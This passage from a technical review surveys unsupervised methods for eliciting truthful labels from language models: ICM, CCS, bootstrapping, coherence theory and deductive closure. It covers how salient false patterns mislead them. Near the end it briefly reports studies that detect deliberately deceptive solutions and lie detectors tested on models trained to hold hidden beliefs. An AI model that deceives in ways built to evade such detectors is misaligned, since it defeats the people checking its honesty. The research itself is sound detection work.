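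The last row has the highest score even though it contains two contradictions, each of which the double sum counts twice. With α at 50, raising the probability of one label from 50% to 52% offsets one contradiction. The penalty is therefore very weak, and Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. Their search repairs contradictions as they arise.

### The search

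The number of possible labellings doubles with each example, so trying them all is infeasible. ICM uses a search similar to simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse labelling early on to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

1. Label eight random examples at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to a labelled one are much more likely to come up, but the search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
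3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more likely, given the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the conflicting pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new labels if the score has risen. If it has fallen by s, keep them with probability e^(−s/T), where the "temperature" T declines as the search goes on.

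The search repairs contradictions before deciding whether to accept or reject a new label. A new label may be correct and still contradict several older, wrong ones. If the decision came first, the search might reject the new label for causing contradictions. Repairing first means it can change the older labels instead.

The small random start is a compromise. When Wen and colleagues labelled every example at the outset, either at random or with the model's own first answers, the search often got stuck. With no labelled examples, the model had too little context to understand the task. After the search, the labels serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for the same model.

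### Results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model judges proposed answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In GSM8K, it judges solutions to school arithmetic problems. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The pretrained models were Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two.

| Source of labels or answers | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
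|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without examples | about 60% | about 48% | about 50% |
| CCS | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| Training on ICM's labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Training on true labels (human labels for Alpaca) | 92.0% | 78.1% | 65.5% |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on the first two tasks and beat human labels on the third, Alpaca. The Alpaca training labels come from one annotator per pair, while the test labels are the majority view of four, so the human training labels are noisy.

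A fourth task resembles weak supervision more closely. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model must identify which one the man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on test pairs, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate. The annotators' labels contained no contradictions, so enforcing consistency would not have changed any of them. Training on ICM's labels gave 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for true labels. ICM did not use the annotators' labels and relied on what the model had already learned about writing styles.

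Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chat assistants. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an early summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that an assistant trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku using ICM's labels beat its human-supervised counterpart. For the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, they used a variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on part of the data and relabels the rest, so the examples don't all have to fit in one prompt. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as its human-supervised counterpart, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The reward model that scored its responses during training was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, so good human labels can still add something that a model doesn't already represent well.

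### Removing consistency and starting from wrong labels

When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, performance on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. The tasks probably differ in how much the search can raise its score by using a single label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that consistency mainly prevents this collapse to one label.

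Another experiment tested whether ICM depends on starting with correct labels. It used TruthfulQA and the 8B model, with all the initial labels wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could revise early labels as it added new ones. This is a mild test, because the model's other knowledge can outweigh a handful of wrong labels. That would not be so if the model itself had learned a false belief.

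In another test, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the true labels until they were as accurate as ICM's labels. ICM's labels still worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. Examples with a few errors that fit this understanding still illustrate one concept, whereas random errors make that concept less clear. This fit is a disadvantage when correcting labels, because nothing in ICM favors correcting an error that matches the model's understanding.

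### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned it. They told the model to judge which poem was better, but didn't tell it about the preference for the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing.

A labelling that always favours poems that mention the sun breaks no consistency rule, and a model that detected the pattern could predict every label from the others. But nothing leads the search to that labelling, because mentioning the sun has little to do with how the model rates a poem. Wen and colleagues call this a lack of salience. No method could discover such a preference without some information about the person who holds it. The result also means that ICM finds the model's interpretation of a task,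 which may differ from what its users intended.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM matter. They used the same datasets and models, and measured how much each component closed the performance gap between the pretrained model without examples and the same model with correctly labelled examples.

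Adding a few examples with random labels to the prompt closed 53 to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with true labels. Such examples show the model the kind of task and the form of the answer, but carry no information about which answers are right. Much of the improvement over the first row of the table above therefore doesn't require consistency or mutual predictability.

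The most useful parts of ICM were consistency and bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples for the next. Together they closed 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. None of these simpler methods calculates mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with far less computation.

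Enforcing consistency worked surprisingly well even without bootstrapping. Shrivastava and colleagues collected the model's zero-shot answers, made them consistent, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process with the updated model. This nearly matched training on true labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

On Alpaca, they scored the claims "A is better" and "B is better" and labelled the higher-scoring one true and the other false. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. If it judged each claim separately, it would label both true, and one label would be wrong. Comparing the probabilities selects A and removes the effect of any general tendency to answer "true". In the capital example, a negation pair corrected nothing on average, because nothing showed which of two conflicting labels to change. Here the model's confidence indicates which one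 to change.

On GSM8K, they labelled the highest-scoring solution to each problem true, along with every solution that reached the same answer, and labelled the rest false. If the model rated every solution more likely false than true, they labelled them all false. Unlike LOVER, this rule therefore does not assume that one of the answers is right.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved by roughly ten points, but the unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some collapsed to between 50 and 55% accuracy after one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse but brought no gain from the extra examples. They argue that small training sets mostly bring out what a model can already do, while large ones teach it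 something new. They did not test ICM itself at the larger size.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and then slowly fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak wouldn't be fair, because finding the peak requires true labels. However, one of Wen's co-authors had reproduced the original findings on another model with separately written code, so the failure may lie in the published code or its settings rather than in the idea.

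The search is also slow. Each time it considers a label, it has to recalculate the predictability of every existing label, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the 70B model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The original paper's prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space raised the pretrained model's accuracy slightly and the accuracy of prompts with random labels by more, so the original baselines were probably too low. Shrivastava and colleagues also built a probe that looks for mutually predictable labels in a model's activations, and it performed about as well as CCS. ICM's large lead over CCS may therefore come more from prompting and fine-tuning than from mutual predictability.

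### The TruthfulQA leak

The most serious problem was with the consistency rule for TruthfulQA. According to the paper, the rule was that two different answers to a question can't both be true. That rule would be hard to apply because many of the benchmark's questions have several compatible right answers, so a program would have to work out which answers conflict. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule actually used came from the benchmark's true labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed.

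Suppose a question has three right answers and three wrong ones. There are 64 ways to label them, but this rule allows only the correct labelling and its exact reversal. If the model confidently labels any one of the six answers correctly, the rule determines the other five. All six labels then count as the model's correct answers, even if it would have guessed most of them without the rule.

Shrivastava and colleagues use the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" as an example. The benchmark counts four of the proposed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, as false. London is easy to reject because the British government sits there. Saint Petersburg is harder to reject because it is a very large city and not a capital, but the rule links the two answers, so rejecting London means rejecting Saint Petersburg too.

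In this case the leak can reveal the correct labels without any knowledge of geography. The four answers name different cities, so at most one can be right, which leaves five possible labellings. The leaked rule requires all four labels to be the same, which allows only two. The only labelling that satisfies both conditions is the correct one, with all four answers false. ICM could exploit this even without an explicit rule against two right answers, because a model would give a low probability to labels that mark four competing answers in a prompt as true.

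The leak probably doesn't explain all of ICM's success on TruthfulQA. Removing the consistency rules, and the leak with them, made the results only moderately worse. Fine-tuning on consistent answers also did worse than fine-tuning on true labels on this dataset, despite having the same leak. But the leak makes the 90.9% hard to interpret and the comparison with CCS unfair, since CCS didn't benefit from it. It may also have helped ICM recover from its wrong start, since Wen and colleagues ran that test on TruthfulQA too.

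A relation is useful for correcting labels only if one can establish it without knowing the answers. The links in the capital example and the rules for Alpaca and GSM8K meet this condition. A program can detect that two claims reverse the same comparison, or that two solutions end in different numbers, without information about which is right. For TruthfulQA, one could ask another model whether two answers conflict, without giving it the true labels. Its judgements would contain some mistakes and rule out fewer labellings, but the resulting accuracy would measure what consistency can achieve when the truth is unknown.

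### Coherence as regularisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ as

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where p is the model's probability. If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, which is only approximately true of language models, the order doesn't matter and χ is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. Without its minus sign, it is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model. Coherent answers have a short description.

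ICM's score differs slightly from coherence because it conditions each label on all the others, not just the earlier ones. This can matter for false beliefs, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "The capital of Australia is on the coast". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to both statements being false, 5% to both being true and zero to the mixed cases. Each label then follows with certainty from the other, so both the truth and the misconception have a mutual predictability of zero, the best possible score. Coherence is −0.07 for the truth and −4.3 for the misconception, because its first term uses the model's probability for one statement without any other labels. In practice, labels on other questions would also affect ICM's choice, but a closely connected group of false labels may lower its score very little.

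Coherence can also favour answers that are individually less popular. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 35% put mustard on burgers and 35% dip fries in ketchup. Only 17.5% use both mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers.

The theory treats coherence as a form of regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated explanations so that a method doesn't merely memorise its training data. Imagine choosing answers to a large set of questions when N randomly drawn questions come with true labels. Many sets of answers fit the labelled questions, and the theory prefers those with a short description. If B is the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers, the accuracy of the chosen answers is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

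1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

The guarantee therefore depends on the probability the model already assigns to the correct answers. For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes/no questions, with N = 500 and δ = 0.05. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of 99%, given the previous ones, then B is about 14.5 bits and the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 63%, so the bound is loose even in this favourable case. If each probability is only 50%, B is 1,000 bits and there is no guarantee until N exceeds 4,000.

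The main theorem shows that a similar lower bound on accuracy, for the worst and rarest outcomes, is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice. They acknowledge that a method that maximises a lower bound need not be the most accurate in typical cases, and they did not compare coherence with other forms of regularisation experimentally. The theorem also assumes some labelled data, whereas ICM has none apart from any the model absorbed in pretraining. The claim that optimising coherence alone achieves the same result is a conjecture.

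One objection is that the most coherent set of answers could be a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining acts as a form of supervision, so most coherent falsehoods start with a low score because they contradict what the model has learned. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their reply is reasonable for an isolated conspiracy theory, which most text contradicts, but weaker for common misconceptions. If a model gave the misconception about Sydney a probability of 60%, coherence would favour it too.

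Some evidence suggests that coherence can reveal falsehoods that a model would miss if it judged each one separately. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, then scored them with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them individually. But when it scored several solutions on related topics together, the honest ones supported one another more. It is unclear whether this would work on deception that nobody had requested.

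Optimising coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 arithmetic problems based on its other answers. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds, but the best rounds of each run averaged 46%. Part of that gap arises because selecting the best round in each run takes advantage of chance variation. The rest suggests that many runs peaked and then declined, as the Alpaca labels did in Shrivastava and colleagues' attempt to reproduce ICM.

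### Moral judgements and group opinions

Later studies have applied ICM successfully to questions of value, where the correct label is usually the one that most people in some group would choose. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four open models on crowd judgements of everyday behaviour. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. On a second benchmark, which covers several moral theories, fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels for most tasks. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant.

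Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one political party. They gave ICM's labels to a chat model as examples and tested it on other questions about the same group. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on a survey of 13 countries was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the true majority opinions. On a survey of American political groups, it was 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with the true majority opinions. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper, so this is not a fully independent replication.

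They repeated the comparison with equally accurate but less coherent labels, which did about eight points worse on both surveys. On the international survey, these labels worked no better than giving the model no examples. This supports Wen and colleagues' finding that a prompt with coherent errors works better than one with scattered errors.

ICM was less reliable with weaker models. OLMo-3-7B, the smallest of the six models Mahbub and colleagues tried, did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of four datasets. ICM also did poorly on groups that the training text may represent poorly. The theory would predict this, because a model trained on little text about a group's opinions won't approximate the truth about them.

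For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, they took four of the questions on which ICM was least certain, fixed their labels to the true majority opinion, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, whereas fixing four labels on randomly chosen questions gave only 42%. Britain also improved substantially and Indonesia modestly. The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact gains are uncertain. In all three countries the coherence score fell as accuracy rose, because the fixed labels ruled out labellings that were more coherent but less accurate.

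## Tests in which a false pattern is easier to find than the truth

ICM couldn't discover a preference for poems about the sun because that pattern was too obscure for the model. A dataset can also contain an irrelevant or false pattern that is easier to find than the truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no pattern can satisfy the CCS losses, so CCS should find the most salient one. Researchers have tested this by adding competing patterns to ordinary datasets and checking which one each method finds.

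### Random words and a character's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran three such experiments in 2023. They used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means, which here sorts the differences within contrast pairs into two clusters.

The simplest experiment used film reviews. Each prompt asked whether a review was positive or negative and ended, after the answer, with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means instead distinguished the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and a substantial number of CCS runs did so perfectly. Calling every banana review positive and every shed review negative satisfies negation, but it is right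 about only half of the reviews because the words were random.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. They introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies, and after the review they added her opinion that it was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have detected the opinion itself, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the answer repeated the word in her opinion.

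Their remaining experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's opinion. The task was to choose between two topics for a text. The prompt showed Alice answering three examples and explained that she is an anti-capitalist who never gives "company" as the topic. Half of the test texts were about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, though CCS did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the right topic. This experiment also has a weakness, because each prompt ended with a statement of what Alice says, and a probe that predicted her answer was arguably judging that statement correctly.

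| Planted pattern | Chinchilla | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words in film reviews | Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance | Similar, with lower accuracy throughout | More resistant, but some CCS runs found the words |
| Alice's stated opinion | One mention was enough to mislead the probes | One mention was enough | Several mentions were necessary |
| Alice's implied opinion | Misled almost half of the CCS runs | CCS mostly detected whether a text was about a company | Accuracy stayed high |

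A probe trained on true labels worked well in all these experiments, which suggests the activations still contained the right answer. However, Farquhar and colleagues tested that probe on its own training examples, and a linear probe can fit almost any pattern if the activations have enough dimensions. Their plots of the activations are stronger evidence. In the film-review experiments, the examples split mainly by the planted pattern, and then less clearly by sentiment.

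Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that, for conceptual reasons, probes of this kind are unlikely to find language models' beliefs even if the models have them. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that label-free probes can find the truth but can't be relied on to find it rather than some other pattern.

### Maths problems with a professor's answer

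*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses rival patterns that are more realistic than the word "banana" added at random, and it tests a wider range of methods. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, covers CCS, PCA, bootstrapped prompts (a faster stand-in for ICM) and easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on labelled easy statements in the hope that it will work on harder ones. Most of the experiments used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, without letting it write out any reasoning.

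For one dataset, Canavan and colleagues took arithmetic problems from GSM8K and gave the model a right and a wrong solution to each. The model had to judge whether one was more correct than the other. They then added one of three distractions, each favouring one of the two solutions at random:

- A line before the solutions reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of them. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
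- One solution had altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks in place of full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- One solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

Always siding with the professor satisfies negation, because it labels exactly one of the two solutions as better. It would also satisfy LOVER's constraints, because it would label exactly one answer per problem as right. But the professor is right only half the time. Suppose a method that is normally right on 80% of problems instead sides with the professor on a third of them. Its accuracy is then (1/3) × 50% + (2/3) × 80% = 70%. So a loss of 10 points can mean that the method sided with the professor on a third of the problems.

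In ordinary text a professor's answer is good evidence, so a model can reasonably give it some weight. The methods had no information showing that this professor was guessing.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor did the most damage because agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This explanation is plausible, but it risks being circular if the damage is the only measure of salience. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, offer an independent measure. They call a feature salient in a dataset if the activations vary a lot along its direction, which researchers can check before running any of these methods.

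Cluster normalisation, which had helped Laurito and colleagues remove a character's opinion, did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA on the problems with a professor.

### Political statements and news comments

The other datasets contain rival patterns that occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for accuracy and political leaning. In the version that Canavan and colleagues used, the two labels were uncorrelated, so a method that tracked leaning would be right about accuracy only half the time.

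When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly tracked political leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of the methods still matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions were combinations of many PCA probes.

Salience may not be the whole explanation, because a model of this size may also not know the relevant facts. One can often guess a statement's political leaning from its wording, but judging a claim about a state's budget, for example, requires knowing the figures. If the model doesn't know them, no method could recover the right answer from its activations. Even then, a user who asked for truth labels would get confident labels that depended on politics.

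Comments from news sites gave a similar result. Canavan and colleagues asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. When they asked about sexual content, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual content, or better. These methods were answering a different question from the one asked, but they weren't finding a falsehood, because toxicity is a real property of the comments. Each answer was also consistent with the answer to the negated question.

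### Training sets with only right or only wrong answers

Most tests of these methods use about as many true statements as false ones, but someone without true labels can't ensure this balance. CCS should perform worse on unbalanced data because it subtracts each group's average activation before training.

Suppose a text's activation contains +v if the text is true and −v if it is false. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every text that calls a solution true is false and contains −v. The average activation of these texts then also contains −v, so subtracting it removes the −v from each of them. Subtracting the average of the texts that call the solutions false removes their +v in the same way. The same should happen, with the signs reversed, if every solution is right.

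Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions to GSM8K problems from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set. But with only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

One possible explanation is that the model registers some mistakes more strongly than others. If a glaring mistake contributes −1.5v and a subtle one −0.5v, subtracting the average of −v leaves −0.5v and +0.5v, so the direction v can still be found. Right solutions may vary less in how obviously right they are, which would explain why they leave a weaker signal. Canavan and colleagues describe the result as surprising and don't test a cause. Someone without true labels doesn't know the training set's balance, which matters a great deal.

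### Value judgements

Some claims have no correct label. Whether the law should recognise a right to bear arms as part of personal liberty depends on values, so a good method should give such a claim an intermediate score. The CCS confidence loss instead penalises intermediate scores.

Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative value judgements, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how confident each method was about the maths, compared with the politics, as

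R = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on politics, Var for their variance and μ for their average. If the maths scores are all +1 or −1 and the political scores are all 0, then R is 100%. If the political scores are also +1 or −1 in equal numbers, R is 50%.

Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones well (AUROC above 0.8), but R was below 60% for every label-free and easy-to-hard method. If the two averages are equal, an R below 60% means the political scores were spread at least four fifths as widely as the maths scores.

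The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, partly because the test mixed two such different kinds of text. Bootstrapped prompting was accurate on the maths but ended up marking all the liberal answers correct. Labels that follow this kind of pattern score well on mutual predictability. A probe trained with true labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for the politics did well, so the activations contained enough information to distinguish the two cases.

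### Why shared misconceptions matter most

Someone checking the labels could notice that they follow a professor or a political party, but would find it much harder to notice that they follow a widespread misconception. A misconception, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, can be fully consistent. It is also likely to be salient, because predicting what people write requires representing what they believe. The supervisor may well share the misconception, in which case the labels will look right.

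Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their simple methods may fail in real applications "where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong".

Research on why models represent truth also suggests that shared errors differ from random ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which every subject has one correct attribute and a small share of the texts are unreliable. Each text mentions two subjects, and an unreliable text gives both of them random attributes. A model can predict the second attribute better if it uses the first to infer whether the text is reliable, so representing truth improves its predictions. Because the errors are random, no wrong attribute becomes common, whereas a misconception is a wrong attribute that many texts repeat. A model trained on texts that repeat a misconception might treat it as the correct attribute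 and the occasional correction as the error.

The outlook is better for misconceptions that experts have publicly refuted. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested myths such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. The models' training data probably included both the myths and their refutations, and the models accepted the myths less than people did. A model can therefore be right where its supervisor is wrong, though a method without labels might still find the popular belief.

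### Combining probes and adding easy examples

The truth may be among the few most salient patterns even if it isn't the most salient. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using random directions or the leading directions from PCA, and weighted them in two ways.

One method sets each probe's direction by consensus. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the existing combination on more than half of the examples. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but it doesn't favour truth over other patterns. If most of the probes partly track political leaning, the combination will too.

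The other used labelled easy examples to give more weight to probes that ranked them correctly. A probe's weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. Even so, if one probe scored 0.9 and 127 others were at chance, the good probe would have only about 30% of the total weight.

On LIAR, only combinations of PCA probes avoided being misled by political leaning, but on the news comments they tracked toxicity like the other methods. Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe on both the CCS losses and the labelled easy examples. Both approaches sometimes beat the standard methods, but not reliably.

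Canavan and colleagues used statements from Marks and Tegmark, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark had chosen simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were likely to understand. Such statements make very reliable anchors, but they can't separate truth from popular opinion.

A probe trained on one kind of statement may not pick out truth in general. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions representing truth were opposite for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A probe trained on one form could therefore be wrong about the other. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the directions were aligned. Canavan and colleagues tried adding more varied statements in preliminary tests on the altered maths problems, but performance was similar.

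Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They gave models labelled examples of obvious claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false), and then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that has learned to judge what sounds true will reject the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and accept the false claim that frogs are reptiles. They repeated the test on versions of the same models saved throughout pretraining. The models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true, and further training did not steadily improve them. The examples fit both patterns, so the outcome depended on the state of the model.

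Labelled statements seem to help probes separate truth from a character's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on true and false statements and applied them while Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Training the model to play a character raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods the character would have believed, although the model answered in character almost every time. The probes therefore mostly did not track the character's beliefs, unlike the label-free probes, which had tracked Alice's opinions.

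However, those falsehoods still scored 0.43 after training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it. Even without role-play, such a probe may give higher scores to claims that people once believed than to other falsehoods. The claims might also just be harder to judge than the ones used to set the scale. Modern text mostly contradicts the beliefs of past centuries, so a misconception that is still widespread would be a harder test.

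Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every promising approach. They left out fine-tuning, which had worked well with ICM's labels, and weak-to-strong methods, which train a student on imperfect labels. They also left out consistency conditions richer than those used by CCS and bootstrapping. Richer conditions could help because the professor's wrong answers were isolated errors. If the professor says that 18 pens are left after someone buys 18 and gives two away, the answer contradicts simple statements about the same problem, and adding those statements could expose the mistake. This would help less with a misconception whose consequences people have also accepted.

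### How a failure can go unnoticed

The researchers found all these failures by comparing the methods' answers with true labels. Without those labels, the results would have looked normal. A probe that separates bananas from sheds can have a very low CCS loss and give the same confident answers on new examples with the same words.

ICM's coherence score can be just as misleading. It fell when Mahbub and colleagues corrected four labels to match the true majority opinion, so someone who saw only the score would have rejected the more accurate labels.

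Even the wording of a prompt can affect a probe's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues found that Chinchilla's probes were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt asked the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The effect was less consistent for the other models. Both prompts are reasonable, and we can tell which works better only by checking the probes against the true labels.

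Validating a method on labelled data before using it on unlabelled data works only if the two datasets present similar difficulties. In the pretraining study by Wen, Wu and colleagues, accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable while the models switched between truth and what sounds true. Similarly, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models that were only prompted to lie. A method that used the models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

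Even the published results may be too favourable. Canavan and colleagues used true labels to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true", and they used the layer where CCS had worked best on the original maths problems. A user without labels would have neither advantage.

Users without true labels can still check a method by adding a random opinion to each of their own examples and measuring how often the method's answers match it. If they match much more than half the time, the method is unreliable on that dataset. Passing this check is only mildly reassuring, because it covers only the pattern the user thought to plant, and users wouldn't think to test for a misconception they share.

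## Deductive closure training: spreading labels from trusted statements by entailment

Someone who trusts a few statements can work out what follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had a language model write out consequences of a statement and then learn from them. The method can also run without any trusted statements, so its results help show how much those statements matter.

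The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. If Charlie Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977, he didn't live in the 21st century. Training a model on the dates makes it more likely to repeat them, but not necessarily to reject the claim that he lived in the 21st century.

### From a seed to a training set

The method starts from statements called seeds.

1. Collect the seeds. They can come from a trusted source, from a user with new information, or from the model itself.
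2. Prompt the model to list statements that each seed implies and others that contradict it. An optional double-check asks the model whether each relation really holds, and drops the doubtful ones.
3. Show the model a few statements labelled true or false, then record the probability it gives to "true" for the seed and for each generated statement.
4. Multiply the probabilities for every labelling that breaks no relation, and keep the labelling with the highest product. If the seed is trusted, fix it as true, which makes its implications true and its contradictions false.
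5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, the statements labelled false also serve as examples of claims to reject.

The relations run only between a seed and the statements generated from it. Each component is therefore star-shaped, with the seed at the centre.

### The same calculation with a true seed and a false one

Suppose the seed is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the implication is "Australia's capital is inland", and the contradiction is "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Five of the eight possible labellings are consistent. If the model gives the implication a probability of 0.4 and the contradiction 0.55, it would mislabel both when judging them separately.

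| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Product if the seed has probability 0.8 | Product if the seed has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | **0.144** | 0.108 |
| False | True | True | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| False | True | False | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| False | False | True | 0.066 | **0.132** |
| False | False | False | 0.054 | 0.108 |

At 0.8, the method accepts the seed and corrects the other two labels. At 0.6, it rejects the true seed and accepts Sydney. The switch happens at about 0.65.

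The seed could instead be the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which implies "Australia's capital is on the coast" and contradicts "Canberra is the capital of Australia". With the same probabilities, the products are also the same. At 0.8, the method accepts the Sydney and coast statements and rejects the Canberra statement, which turns two correct labels into wrong ones. At 0.6, it rejects the Sydney statement and labels all three correctly. But if a user has fixed the false seed as true, the method spreads the error however low a probability the model gives the seed.

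The selection step labels any seed with a probability below 50% false, even if it is true, unless the seed has a trusted label. It can also reject a seed that the model rates as likely, because an unlikely consequence counts against the seed. A likely consequence doesn't support the seed, since false statements can have true consequences.

### Fact-checking with and without trusted seeds

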